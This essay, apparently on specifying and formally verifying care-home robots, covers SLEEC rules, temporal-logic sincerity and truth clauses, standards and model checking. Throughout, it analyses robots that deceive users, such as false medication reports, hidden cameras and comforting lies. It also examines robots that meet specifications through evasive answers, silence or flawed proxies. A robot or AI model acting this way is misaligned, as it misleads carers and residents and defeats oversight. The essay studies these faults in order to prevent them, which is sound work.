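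Much of the other research on apologies is about errors, so it may not apply to lies. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology after a planned failure restored some trust, but it improved people's view of the robot's communication more than of its competence. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test humorous apologies. They expect these to work better than ordinary ones after a small error, but no better, or worse, after a serious one.

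These studies all measure whether people trust the robot again, but not whether that trust is warranted. If the robot's program still contains the rule that produced the lie, an apology that fully restores trust leaves people less protected than before. Before the robot apologizes, the care home should correct the rule and tell everyone who acted on the false statement that it was false.

### Rules between a ban and permission

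Three compromises are possible. A rule could allow deception if the person has agreed to it beforehand, or if the robot discloses it afterwards, or if it concerns anything except the robot itself. Each gives a bad answer in at least one case:

| Case | Prior consent | Disclosure afterwards | Ban only on deception about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the widow that her husband is coming | Allowed if she agreed while she was well | Allowed, but disclosure brings back the grief | Allowed |
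| "Help is close" in a rescue | Usually forbidden, as nobody could ask her | Allowed | Allowed |
| False report that a resident took her tablets | Forbidden unless the nurse agreed | Allowed, but perhaps too late | Allowed |
| Secret filming | Allowed if the consent covers it | Allowed, but too late | Forbidden |

Prior consent is the most respectful of the three. Someone in the early stages of dementia could say that she would rather not hear about her husband's death again and again. But the consent has to be specific. Rosero and colleagues describe test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum that took intimate pictures in people's homes, including of someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures, and some ended up on social media. The maker, iRobot, confirmed that the people had consented to image collection in their user agreements, but they surely had not expected this. A resident's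 consent to "reassuring communication" in a contract would be just as inadequate, and a relative's signature would not count as the resident's own consent.

Disclosing a deception afterwards works for the rescue, because the person can learn the truth once she is safe. It also discourages lies that the maker would be ashamed to admit. But it can't undo a missed dose or a recording of someone undressing, and it doesn't protect people from what Sætra calls partial deception. In partial deception, someone knows that a robot is a machine but still can't help responding to it as though it were alive.

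The third rule has some support in the survey, but it would permit the false report about the tablets, which is the most dangerous lie in the care home. It is also hard to ban only hidden abilities, as Danaher's distinction might suggest. Sætra objects that a robot that fakes a quality also conceals the lack of it. For example, a robot that pretends to ponder a question hides that it could answer at once. He is right that faking and hiding overlap, although a hidden camera can harm someone in ways that a fake pause can't.

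A ban with a few exceptions works better than any of these rules alone. The robot may bluff in a game if the players know that bluffing is part of it. A resident may choose in advance, with her carers, how the robot should answer a particular painful question, and her carers can review that choice as her condition changes. The robot must still record what it told her, and no exception allows deception in its reports to staff or about its cameras.

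Even the exception for painful questions may not be worth building into a robot. Arkin asks how anyone can ensure that a robot deceives only in the context its designers intended. In a planned robot, a later update could extend the rule to other questions. A learned robot trained to falsely reassure the widow might also start to falsely reassure the nurse. If the resident has asked for a comforting lie, a carer can tell it, and the robot only needs to fetch the carer.

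## Writing the requirement as a specification

A care home that bans deception in its robot's reports still has to decide what counts as a report and how to check one. Two reasonable people could watch the same evening medication round and disagree about whether the robot had followed the principle "The robot must not deceive its users". A specification replaces the principle with clauses that settle such disagreements, for example "the robot reports tablets as taken only after its camera has recorded the resident swallowing them".

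### The UK principles of robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that nobody had required the group to produce anything, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. They drafted five principles, which went online in 2011 and appeared in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

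Under these principles, designers should not build robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. Robots should comply with the law, including privacy law, and be safe and secure. They should not deceive vulnerable users, and people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. None of the five principles requires a robot to do its job well. Boden and colleagues addressed the principles to the people who design, sell and use robots. They think Asimov was wrong to address his fictional laws to the robots themselves, because robots are tools and only people can be responsible.

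The fourth principle, on deception, has two versions, and Boden and colleagues found it the hardest of the five to phrase. In the semi-legal version, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and people should be able to see that a robot is a machine. The version for the general public covers only "the illusion of emotions and intent". A camera hidden behind a robot's closed eyes would arguably break the first version, but it has little to do with an illusion of emotions. Neither version clearly covers the false report about the tablets, which misleads a nurse who isn't a vulnerable user in the usual sense and may not exploit anyone.

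The commentary on this principle comes closer to a checkable requirement. Boden and colleagues worried that a maker could tell someone attached to a robot toy that the toy had needs, and charge for meeting them. They wanted anyone dealing with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. They suggested a visible bar code, or a register that lists what the robot can do. An inspector could quickly check whether the care-home robot has a code and whether its entry lists all its cameras. But a robot could pass this inspection and still report untaken tablets as taken, and a resident with dementia is unlikely to look up the entry.

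Sharkey and Sharkey consider the principle a step in the right direction but want a fuller account of deception. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether it even describes the nature of robots correctly. Boden and colleagues did not intend the principles as hard-and-fast laws, but the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots.

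### Why everyday rules are hard to specify

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulties of writing specifications for driverless cars, drones, care robots and other autonomous systems. One is that many rules people follow easily are too vague for a machine. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learner drivers pick up what this means from instructors, who spend much of their time on special cases.

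A care home might tell its staff not to disturb residents unnecessarily. For a robot, an engineer could replace this with "between 10 pm and 7 am, enter a bedroom only if a dose is due or the resident has called". Anyone can check the robot's log to see whether it followed this rule, but the rule would let the robot wake someone for a vitamin pill. Making a rule precise can change what it permits, so the home has to validate the new rule, which means checking that it still captures what people need.

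Other rules depend on what people will do. Under the Highway Code, drivers should also not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down, and whether a car breaks this rule depends partly on the other driver. Engineers can make an assumption about how other drivers behave, but the car may no longer be safe if the assumption is false. People also change. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a powered mobility device for a disabled child, who needs different help as her skills develop. A resident recovering from surgery may walk slowly in October and quickly in January, so a model of how she moves in the corridor can become wrong even if the robot stays the same.

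A specification should also cover situations that go beyond a robot's training. Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss drones that learn to land in gusty wind and may meet conditions they have never experienced. Engineers can't list all such situations in advance, so they may have to specify a general response, such as "if the robot does not recognise the situation, it stops and calls a nurse". This helps only if the robot can tell that it doesn't recognise the situation.

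A learned component can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite AI systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on irrelevant features. In the care home, a learned robot might identify a resident's tablets by the colour of her dish instead of by the label. Engineers can't easily forbid this in a clause about the network's internal workings, but they can require the robot to pick the right tablets after someone has swapped the dishes.

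Developers also have to choose carefully what a learned system should match. They sometimes define success as agreement with an expert, such as a radiologist. If the care-home robot's developers define it as agreement with the carers' charts, and some carers tick "taken" without looking, a robot that does the same will meet its specification.

Finally, specifications leave things out. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. When engineers gave this requirement to a program that designs controllers automatically, the program reported that no controller could meet it, because the specification didn't rule out walls moving and hitting the robot. The engineers had to add the assumption that walls stay still, which a person would take for granted. Similarly, no controller can guarantee that the care-home robot stays out of other people's bedrooms if a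 resident might push it through a door.

Narrow tasks are much easier to specify. In *Soft Gripping*, Abeywickrama, Le and colleagues (2023) wrote a specification for a soft, two-fingered gripper that picks groceries. One clause requires the gripper to hold an item for at least 10 seconds without dropping it, 95% of the time. Another limits it to 1 newton of force and 1 millimetre of fingertip movement when picking up a strawberry. Their table lists checks, such as repeated trials and force sensors, for 20 of the 22 engineering clauses.

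The table covers none of the four ethics clauses. Under one of them, the gripper "shall avoid exploiting humans' trust heuristics", the mental shortcuts that lead people to trust familiar things. This comes close to a ban on deception. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a gripper that resembles a hand may seem safer than it is, and they recommend keeping people out of its working area. But the clause has no threshold or test, so two inspectors could disagree about whether a gripper meets it.

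### Rules with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose a way to turn principles into rules that a robot can follow. They call the results SLEEC rules, because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They illustrate the method with a robot that helps people get dressed:

1. The people involved, such as users, lawyers and engineers, identify the principles that matter, including autonomy and privacy.
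2. For each principle, they look for a proxy, which is something the robot can act on, and match it to the robot's abilities. Following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting her autonomy, and the robot can do so through voice recognition. This leads to a preliminary rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. They look for concerns that the rule raises. The user may be half dressed, so opening the curtains could violate her privacy.
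4. They identify the conflict, in this case between autonomy and privacy, and resolve it if they can.
5. They extend the rule with exceptions.

For the evening tablets, the principle could be that staff must be able to rely on the robot's reports. A proxy would be that the robot reports only what its camera has recorded. This raises a privacy concern, because the robot would be filming a resident in her bedroom as she swallows her tablets. The home could resolve the conflict by letting residents decline to be watched and having the robot report "not seen" when they do. The nurse would then know that she had to ask the resident herself.

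SLEEC rules usually have the form "when A then B unless C". Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) note in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that one could also write "if A and not C then B". They chose "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read. In one of their examples, a user refuses medicine that isn't critical to her health. The robot does not give it to her, unless she has refused it a set number of times, in which case the robot reports this to a supervisor. Insulin would need a different rule, because missing it could seriously harm someone with diabetes.

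In this approach, people make the moral choice and the robot carries it out. Townsend and colleagues ask these people to choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A care-home manager would have to write the rule about refusals as if she might be the resident.

The order of the exceptions matters too. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a humanoid that guides patients with diabetes through exercises at a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules is as follows:

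- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on a screen how she wants to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. The robot therefore alerts the nurse if a patient stopped early, has already had encouragement and now has a sore knee. If her knee hurts but the robot has not encouraged her yet, the rule can be read in two ways. On a simple reading, the last exception still takes priority and the robot alerts the nurse immediately. But De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the robot should consider physical problems only after encouraging the patient, so that it doesn't interrupt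 sessions unnecessarily. They leave severe problems to another part of the program. Two programmers could read the English rule differently and build robots that treat the same patient differently.

A precise logical form prevents this kind of misunderstanding. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) provides one that standard reasoning programs can use to work out what a robot should do in a given situation.

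Rules that are clear on their own can still conflict. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, discuss a robot that supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It has two rules for emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call the emergency services within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call them within 4 minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

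Suppose the user falls and declines help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The first rule requires a call within three minutes of her fall, and the second forbids calling until four minutes after it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot would then always have at least a minute left to call after an alarm.

The rule about falls had a more serious fault. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the robot would treat her as though she had refused help and would not call. The corrected rule bans the call only if she is responsive and does not agree. To follow it, the robot must also be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether she answers. The care home could easily make the opposite mistake with a rule like "knock, then enter unless the resident objects", which would treat a sleeping resident as though she had agreed.

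Software can help find such faults, but only if someone has specified what the robot is for. Here it could detect the problem because its users had specified that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people have thought of every exception. Calinescu and colleagues add that the project should stop if the people involved can't agree on the rules, or if the robot can't have the abilities the rules require. They consider this a good outcome because it prevents the use of a robot that would violate people's norms.

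### The care-home requirement in temporal logic

Once people have agreed on the rules, engineers can write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. With these terms, a rule can describe a whole evening instead of a single moment. In the table, *p* and *q* stand for any statements, such as "the robot is in room 9".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
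| ¬*p* | *p* is not true |
| *p* ∧ *q* | *p* and *q* are both true |
| *p* ∨ *q* | at least one of *p* and *q* is true |
| *p* → *q* | if *p* is true, then *q* is true |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later moment |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later moment |
| B *p* | the robot believes *p* |

The last symbol comes from the logic of belief and is not part of ordinary temporal logic. The first demand, that the robot do its task, could look like this:

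G (asked → F (delivered ∨ failureReported))

The specification requires that whenever someone asks for the tablets, the robot eventually either delivers them or reports that it couldn't. Reporting covers cases like the flooded corridor, where the robot can't deliver the tablets but can still tell the nurse.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers the tablets months late still satisfies this clause. Engineers can replace F with F≤20, meaning "within 20 minutes". If a resident asks on Monday and again on Tuesday, a single delivery on Tuesday satisfies the original clause for both requests, so each request needs its own number. A robot that immediately reports failure every time also satisfies the clause, so the home also has to set a success rate, such as 99.9% of deliveries, and measure it in trials.

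For the second demand, that the robot keep to what people may rightly expect, one clause could cover bedrooms. For every bedroom *r*:

G (enters(*r*) → licence(*r*))

The robot enters a room only if it has a licence to do so. Most of the moral content is in the definition of a licence, which is where the SLEEC exceptions belong:

licence(*r*) = (deliveryTo(*r*) ∧ ¬refused(*r*)) ∨ invited(*r*) ∨ emergency(*r*)

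The robot may enter a resident's room if it has a delivery for that room and the resident hasn't told it to stay out, if she has invited it in, or if there is an emergency inside. Saving time is not one of these conditions, so the robot may not cut through room 9 just to reach room 12 faster.

The verb also matters. Using "enters" would allow a robot to stay in the room all night after delivering the tablets, while using "is in" would put it in breach as soon as the delivery was complete, before it could leave. A better specification keeps "enters" and requires the robot to leave within two minutes after its licence ends.

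Even then, the clause covers only one expectation. Residents are also entitled to expect the robot to knock and not to tell visitors which tablets a resident takes, and each of these needs its own clause. The second demand is an open list, which the home has to add to whenever a reasonable complaint reveals something missing.

### Sincerity and truth

For the third demand, let "given" mean that the right resident has swallowed this evening's tablets. If it meant only that the dish had reached her table, the robot could keep to every clause below and still mislead the nurse. Two clauses then limit when the robot may say the word:

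Sincerity: G (says("given") → B given)

Truth: G (says("given") → given)

Under the first, the robot says "given" only if it believes that the resident has taken the tablets. Under the second, it says so only if she really has. A robot can meet either condition without the other:

| What happens before the robot says "given" | Sincere? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It sees her swallow the tablets | Yes | Yes |
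| The tablets are under a napkin, and it concludes from the empty dish that she has taken them | Yes | No |
| It never checks, but she has in fact taken them | No | Yes |
| It sees the tablets still in the dish | No | No |

Sincerity depends on the robot's program. If the program stores its beliefs explicitly, engineers can check automatically that the belief comes first on every path that leads to the word "given". Truth also depends on the camera, the light and the napkin, so engineers can guarantee it only if they assume that the robot perceives everything correctly. Without that assumption, they can only measure how often it is wrong. Suppose the robot makes 40 deliveries a day, residents leave their tablets in 10% of cases, and in 2% of those cases the robot wrongly believes the tablets were taken. It will then make a sincere but false report about once every 12 or 13 days.

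A home that demanded only sincerity would have to accept a robot with a terrible camera. A programmer could also meet the demand by having the robot believe "given" as soon as the dish touches the table. The specification therefore also needs a clause about evidence that lets the robot form this belief only after its camera has recorded the resident swallowing. If the home demanded only truth, a robot that always said "given" without looking would have a perfect record as long as residents happened to take all their tablets during the trial month.

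A learned robot may have no stored belief that engineers can examine. They can instead use the behavioural idea of belief from the causal definition of deception and ask whether the robot would have said something else if it had seen the tablets in the dish. They can test this by leaving tablets in some dishes and comparing the robot's reports. This provides evidence of sincerity in the situations tested, but can't show that the robot will always be sincere.

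Neither clause rules out misleading people with true statements. A robot that gives the evasive answer "I delivered them at eight" satisfies both clauses because it hasn't used the word "given". Engineers could close this gap by requiring the robot to answer questions about whether a resident has taken her tablets only with "given", "left" or "not seen", and by giving "left" and "not seen" their own sincerity and truth clauses. They should also count as a report any signal that staff treat as one, such as a tick on the chart or a green light. But this works only for questions that someone has anticipated.

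Silence is an even easier way around the clauses, since a robot that never says "given" can't break them. The home can add a duty to speak:

G (B left → F≤10 says("left"))

If the robot believes that the resident has not taken her tablets, it must report this within 10 minutes. This clause does not cover other omissions, such as failing to mention that a camera is still recording or that a remote operator has taken over. A general ban on such omissions would have to forbid the robot from leaving anyone with a false belief that it could correct. To comply, the robot would need to know what each person believes, which is one of the things Abeywickrama and colleagues found hard to specify. It might also interrupt people constantly to correct trivial mistakes. The home probably has to list the subjects the robot must raise unprompted, including medication, falls, cameras and remote control.

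### What standards and laws already require

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard closest to the care-home robot. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch and carry things at home, but not medical devices. It requires makers to reduce the risk of injury, including injury from the robot's own wrong decisions. It therefore covers the first two demands only where failing to meet them could hurt someone. For example, a robot could enter the wrong bedroom every night and falsely report where it had been, and still count as safe under the standard.

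ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as those that walk on two legs. These robots need special rules because cutting the power, the usual way to stop a machine in an emergency, can make them fall over. The standard won't cover robots in care homes, but it will be relevant there as a model, since a humanoid that collapsed onto a resident could injure her badly.

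China published a framework for standards on humanoids and embodied AI in 2026. It covers computing, components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. How much it protects users from unreliable or deceptive robots will depend on the detailed standards under each heading.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires information about how the system is likely to behave, and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A care home could ask for level 3, so that a resident could find out why the robot had come into her room. Level 3 mainly serves the second demand. It also makes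 some deception harder to hide, but a clear explanation can still be false, so the home would need a truth clause for explanations as well.

The EU's Machinery Regulation turns part of the second demand into law. Makers must ensure that machines with self-evolving behaviour stay within their defined task and movement space. Machines designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must also, where appropriate, communicate what they are going to do and why. The first requirement resembles the bedroom clause if the maker defines the movement space room by room. The second helps "operators", the Regulation's term for people who install, run, adjust, maintain or move the machine, which may not include a resident in her doorway.

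The EU's AI Act comes closest to the third demand. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban, similar to the UK's fourth principle, covers systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A robot that told lonely residents it would miss them, so that they signed away their savings to keep it, could well fall under these bans. A careless rule that makes a robot say "given" too early probably would not, because nobody chose it as a deceptive technique.

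The Act also requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. Townsend and colleagues noted, when the Act was still a proposal, that a robot that detects whether its user is upset could trigger such a duty. The first rule adds little for a humanoid that is plainly a machine. It also does not address cases where people think they are dealing with an AI system but a hidden person is operating the robot remotely.

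| Standard or law | Status | Does its task | Keeps to rightful expectations | Does not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, with a revision to cover service robots | Only where failure could injure | Only for safety | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation, planned for 2028 | Only where failure could injure | Only for safety | No |
| China's humanoid framework | Published in 2026 | Depends on the detailed standards | Depends on the detailed standards | Depends on the detailed standards |
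| IEEE 7001 | Published in 2022, voluntary | No | Partly, through explanations | Partly, by making behaviour easier to question |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Only where failure could injure | Partly, through limits on task and space | No |
| EU AI Act, rules on manipulation and disclosure | In force since February 2025 (manipulation) and August 2026 (disclosure) | No | Partly, through disclosure | Partly, mainly for deliberate and harmful deception |

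None of these rules clearly requires a robot to say "given" only when the resident has taken her tablets. Medical-device law may be stricter, but only if the maker sells the robot as medical equipment. A care home that buys an ordinary service robot would have to write the sincerity and truth clauses into its contract, along with the error rate it will accept and the right to test whether the robot meets it.

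## Proving properties of a robot's decisions before use

Once the sincerity and truth clauses are in the contract, the care home needs evidence that the robot meets them. Trials provide some, but they easily miss rare faults. Model checking automatically searches all of a system's possible runs for one that breaks a stated property. It finds rare faults as reliably as common ones, but only if they are present in the description of the system that the engineers search.

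### How model checking works

Engineers first describe the robot as a set of states (situations it can be in) and transitions (steps from one state to the next). Suppose a robot brings a resident a cup of water. When it detects her pull on the cup, it opens its gripper and records the belief "delivered". This belief means that she has the water, so it becomes false if she drops the cup.

| State | Robot believes "delivered" | She has the water | Robot says "delivered" | Possible next states |
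|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waiting for an order | No | No | No | 1, 2 |
| 2. Carrying the cup | No | No | No | 2, 3 |
| 3. Cup in her hand | Yes | Yes | No | 4, 5 |
| 4. Cup on the floor | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 5. Reporting, cup in her hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 6. Reporting, cup on the floor | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |

The model checker starts in state 1 and checks the clause there. It then looks up the possible next states, checks the clause in each one it hasn't visited yet, and continues until no new states are left. If a state breaks the clause, the program prints the path that led to it, which engineers call a counterexample.

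The sincerity clause, G (says("delivered") → B delivered), holds. The robot says "delivered" only in states 5 and 6, and in both it believes the cup was delivered. Every run, however long, passes through only these six states, so the clause holds on every run. The truth clause, G (says("delivered") → delivered), fails in state 6. The counterexample is the run 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, in which the robot waits, carries the cup and hands it over, the resident drops it, and the robot reports it as delivered.

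An engineer can see from this run that nothing makes the robot give up its belief when the cup falls. She might have the robot look at the resident's hand before it reports. The model checker would then find a run in which the cup falls between the look and the report. She can shorten that gap, but to close it she has to assume that the resident keeps hold of the cup for a moment. Or she can change the report to "She had the water at 8:04", which stays true whatever happens to the cup.

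Clauses with "eventually" need a different kind of search, because no single state can violate them. Suppose the robot must eventually report after it picks up the cup. In the table, the robot can stay in state 2 forever, for example because a laundry trolley never moves, so the counterexample is a loop. The engineer could fix this by adding a time limit, after which the robot reports that it has failed.

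To find such loops, the model checker searches for a run that satisfies the opposite of the clause. Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy* illustrates this with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 and moves it one step at a time towards 2. To prove that the number eventually reaches 2, the checker searches for a run in which it never does. No such run exists, because a run that starts at 1 or 3 reaches 2 in one step and a run that starts at 4 reaches it in two.

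The number of possible states in a description of a real robot grows quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and thirty in more than a billion. Engineers therefore have to leave most of the world out of the description.

### Proving what a robot tries to do

Fisher and Dennis search only the robot's decisions, which Fisher's design leaves to a separate program called the rational agent. The agent has a limited number of options at any moment, while a gripper can move in infinitely many ways.

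Fisher (2015), in *Verifiable Autonomy*, lists the parts of such a program: beliefs, goals, plans for reaching the goals, actions, and a way of choosing between goals or plans. His sample plan applies when the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. It goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. A plan for the cup of water could look like this:

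- **Goal:** the resident has water.
- **Conditions:** the robot believes that she asked for it and that she hasn't told it to stay out.
- **Steps:** fill the cup, go to her room, hand it over, add the belief "delivered", report "delivered".

The plan adds its belief as a step, as Fisher's does, without checking what happened to the cup. The model checker found the same fault in the table, and in the plan an engineer can point to the line that causes it.

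Fisher and Dennis use a tool called AJPF, which checks the agent's actual program instead of a separate description of it. The program runs on a modified version of the software that runs Java programs, which records every choice and goes back to try the alternatives. Engineers therefore don't need a separate description of the decision program, which might be wrong, but they still have to simulate the program's surroundings. Checking this way is also slower, taking minutes or hours instead of seconds.

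In AJPF, engineers can write properties about what an agent believes, wants, intends and has just done. For example, a property can require that a search robot believes it is time to leave only if it believes that its search has succeeded or that the area is empty. This property has the same form as the sincerity clause. Fisher and Dennis also checked a drone-flying agent with 36 plans against rules from the official Rules of the Air.

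A proof of this kind covers "what the autonomous system chooses to do, given its beliefs", not its effect on the world. In one of Fisher's examples, if a patient is in danger, a controller must believe with 95% probability that, within two minutes, a helper robot will *want* to assist the patient. The helper could satisfy this property even if a broken wheel kept it from reaching the patient.

The approach therefore suits some parts of the three-part requirement better than others. Engineers could prove that the care-home robot meets the sincerity clause and that it never decides to enter a bedroom it believes it has no licence to enter. They can't use this approach to prove that it won't misread a door number.

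### A home assistant and a robot near a hole

*Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, by Webster and colleagues, applies model checking to the program that schedules the activities of the Care-O-bot, a personal assistant robot in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. The researchers modelled the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language others had used to describe teams of people and robots in space exploration. Software then translated the model for an existing model checker.

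They verified four properties drawn from the system's requirements, then refined their model of the surroundings three times to make it more accurate and the results more persuasive. Such refinements matter in a home because what the robot should do depends on what people do. For example, a proof that assumed a resident always gets up at seven would be of little use if she got up during the night.

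The same group has also studied situations in which every option is bad. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, accept that there is no obvious way to give computers a human understanding of ethics. Instead, they have people rank the possible harms and then check that the robot follows the ranking. In the tutorial's example, a failing drone has to crash on a school, a field full of animals or a road, and its ranking puts people before animals and animals before property. Engineers can prove that if the drone's choice violates some ethical concern, every alternative would have violated one at least as serious. But the proof depends on what the drone believes, so it would still hold if the drone crashed on a busy road it believed was empty.

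Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a robot that can prevent accidents. Winfield and colleagues built the original version with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people heading towards a hole. The rescuer robot predicted the outcome of each possible move and could block a "person" to turn them aside. It succeeded every time with one "person", but when there were two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

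For the model checker, Dennis and colleagues reduced this to a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot first kept only the moves that were best for the people, then narrowed these to the ones that were best for itself, and from those chose the one that brought it closest to its goal.

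The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen into the hole. But in a probabilistic version of the model, the second person fell into the hole 71.9% of the time.

Both results are correct. The robot's first move was always to a far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. By the time the second person was in danger, the hole left the robot no safe path, so the proven property no longer required a rescue. Dennis and colleagues explain that the robot predicts the results of only one move at a time and doesn't detect when a harmless move will leave it with only bad ones. Care home staff who read only the property might well believe the robot reliably rescues people.

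Dennis and colleagues also checked the ethical part of the program on its own. They gave it four actions, each with any combination of four outcomes, such as "person falls in the hole" or "robot collides". This makes 16 sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 combinations in all. In every combination, the program chose an action that put a person in the hole only if all the other actions did so too. However, the program counts a given outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances. They say this is too simple for many situations, especially when a home robot has to weigh privacy against reporting.

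### Proof, simulation and physical tests

The project that studied the Care-O-bot also studied a factory robot, BERT 2, according to Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes checking one of the robot's tasks in three ways. In this task, BERT 2 picks up an object and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set targets of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

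They began with a model in which some transitions have probabilities, so that the model checker can calculate how likely the robot is to succeed. They had no measurements yet, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%, because the robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three gave the right answer.

Only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The simulated robot often dropped the object, a possibility the model did not include. The researchers then had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped it three times, so the model had overestimated the reliability of the robot's grip and the simulator had underestimated it.

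Next, ten people each did ten handovers with the real robot, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the hand's position three times. After the researchers adjusted the simulator to match these results, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model made almost no difference at first. The model let a sensor that had made an error try again moments later, but the researchers had measured how often a sensor failed in a whole handover. Once they allowed each sensor one reading per handover and added the other failures, the calculation came to this:

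0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The four numbers are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and avoids a software crash. The crash rate came from 500 simulator runs. In one of them, the movement-planning software didn't respond in time, and the control program had no way of handling this. If the real robot has the same fault at the same rate, 100 tests with people had an 82% chance of missing it.

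A laptop built the final model, which had 15,623 states, in about 41 seconds and calculated the success rate in a fraction of a second. The three methods now gave 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, which Webster and colleagues summarise as 87.9% ± 0.1%. That margin describes only how closely the methods agree, and they agree largely because the researchers adjusted two of them to fit the third. The 88 successes in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 93%, but that range is still enough to conclude that the robot misses the factory target.

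Combining methods was more useful for finding mistakes than for making the final figure more precise. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, likewise argue that engineers should not rely on a single technique. But several methods can overlook the same error. BERT 2 must not let go if the person isn't ready. The model checker calculated a 100% chance that the robot would meet this requirement, but the person in the model always behaved correctly, and the sensors never wrongly indicated that someone was ready. Everyone in the physical tests was ready, so nobody could measure that error. The simulator tested the requirement in 53 runs without finding a violation, but it counted the person as ready whenever the sensors indicated that they were.

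Letting go too early could be the robot's most serious error in a care home, since it might spill hot tea on someone's lap. Researchers could test for this error fairly simply by telling some of the volunteers to look away or keep their hands still, and counting how often the robot lets go.

### Wrong models and missing properties

One objection to all such proofs is that the model may not match the robot or its surroundings. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues accept that nobody can describe the real world both finitely and accurately, and that any simplified description is likely to be wrong in some way. They add that a robot and its surroundings change after a regulator has approved the robot.

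This is a good reason to ask for the assumptions along with the proof. If the maker assumed that residents keep hold of a cup for at least a second, a nurse can point out that one resident has a severe tremor. She couldn't do that if she knew only that the maker had proved something. For the same reason, it makes sense to keep checking the robot once it is in use, as Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*. They doubt that agreement between several methods beforehand will always be enough.

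The engineers may also prove the wrong property. Fisher and Dennis's drone follows a rule that aircraft near an airfield make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Under another rule, two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right. The tutorial notes that such rules can conflict. Even with a correct proof that it always obeys the first rule, a drone could turn the wrong way in front of an oncoming plane.

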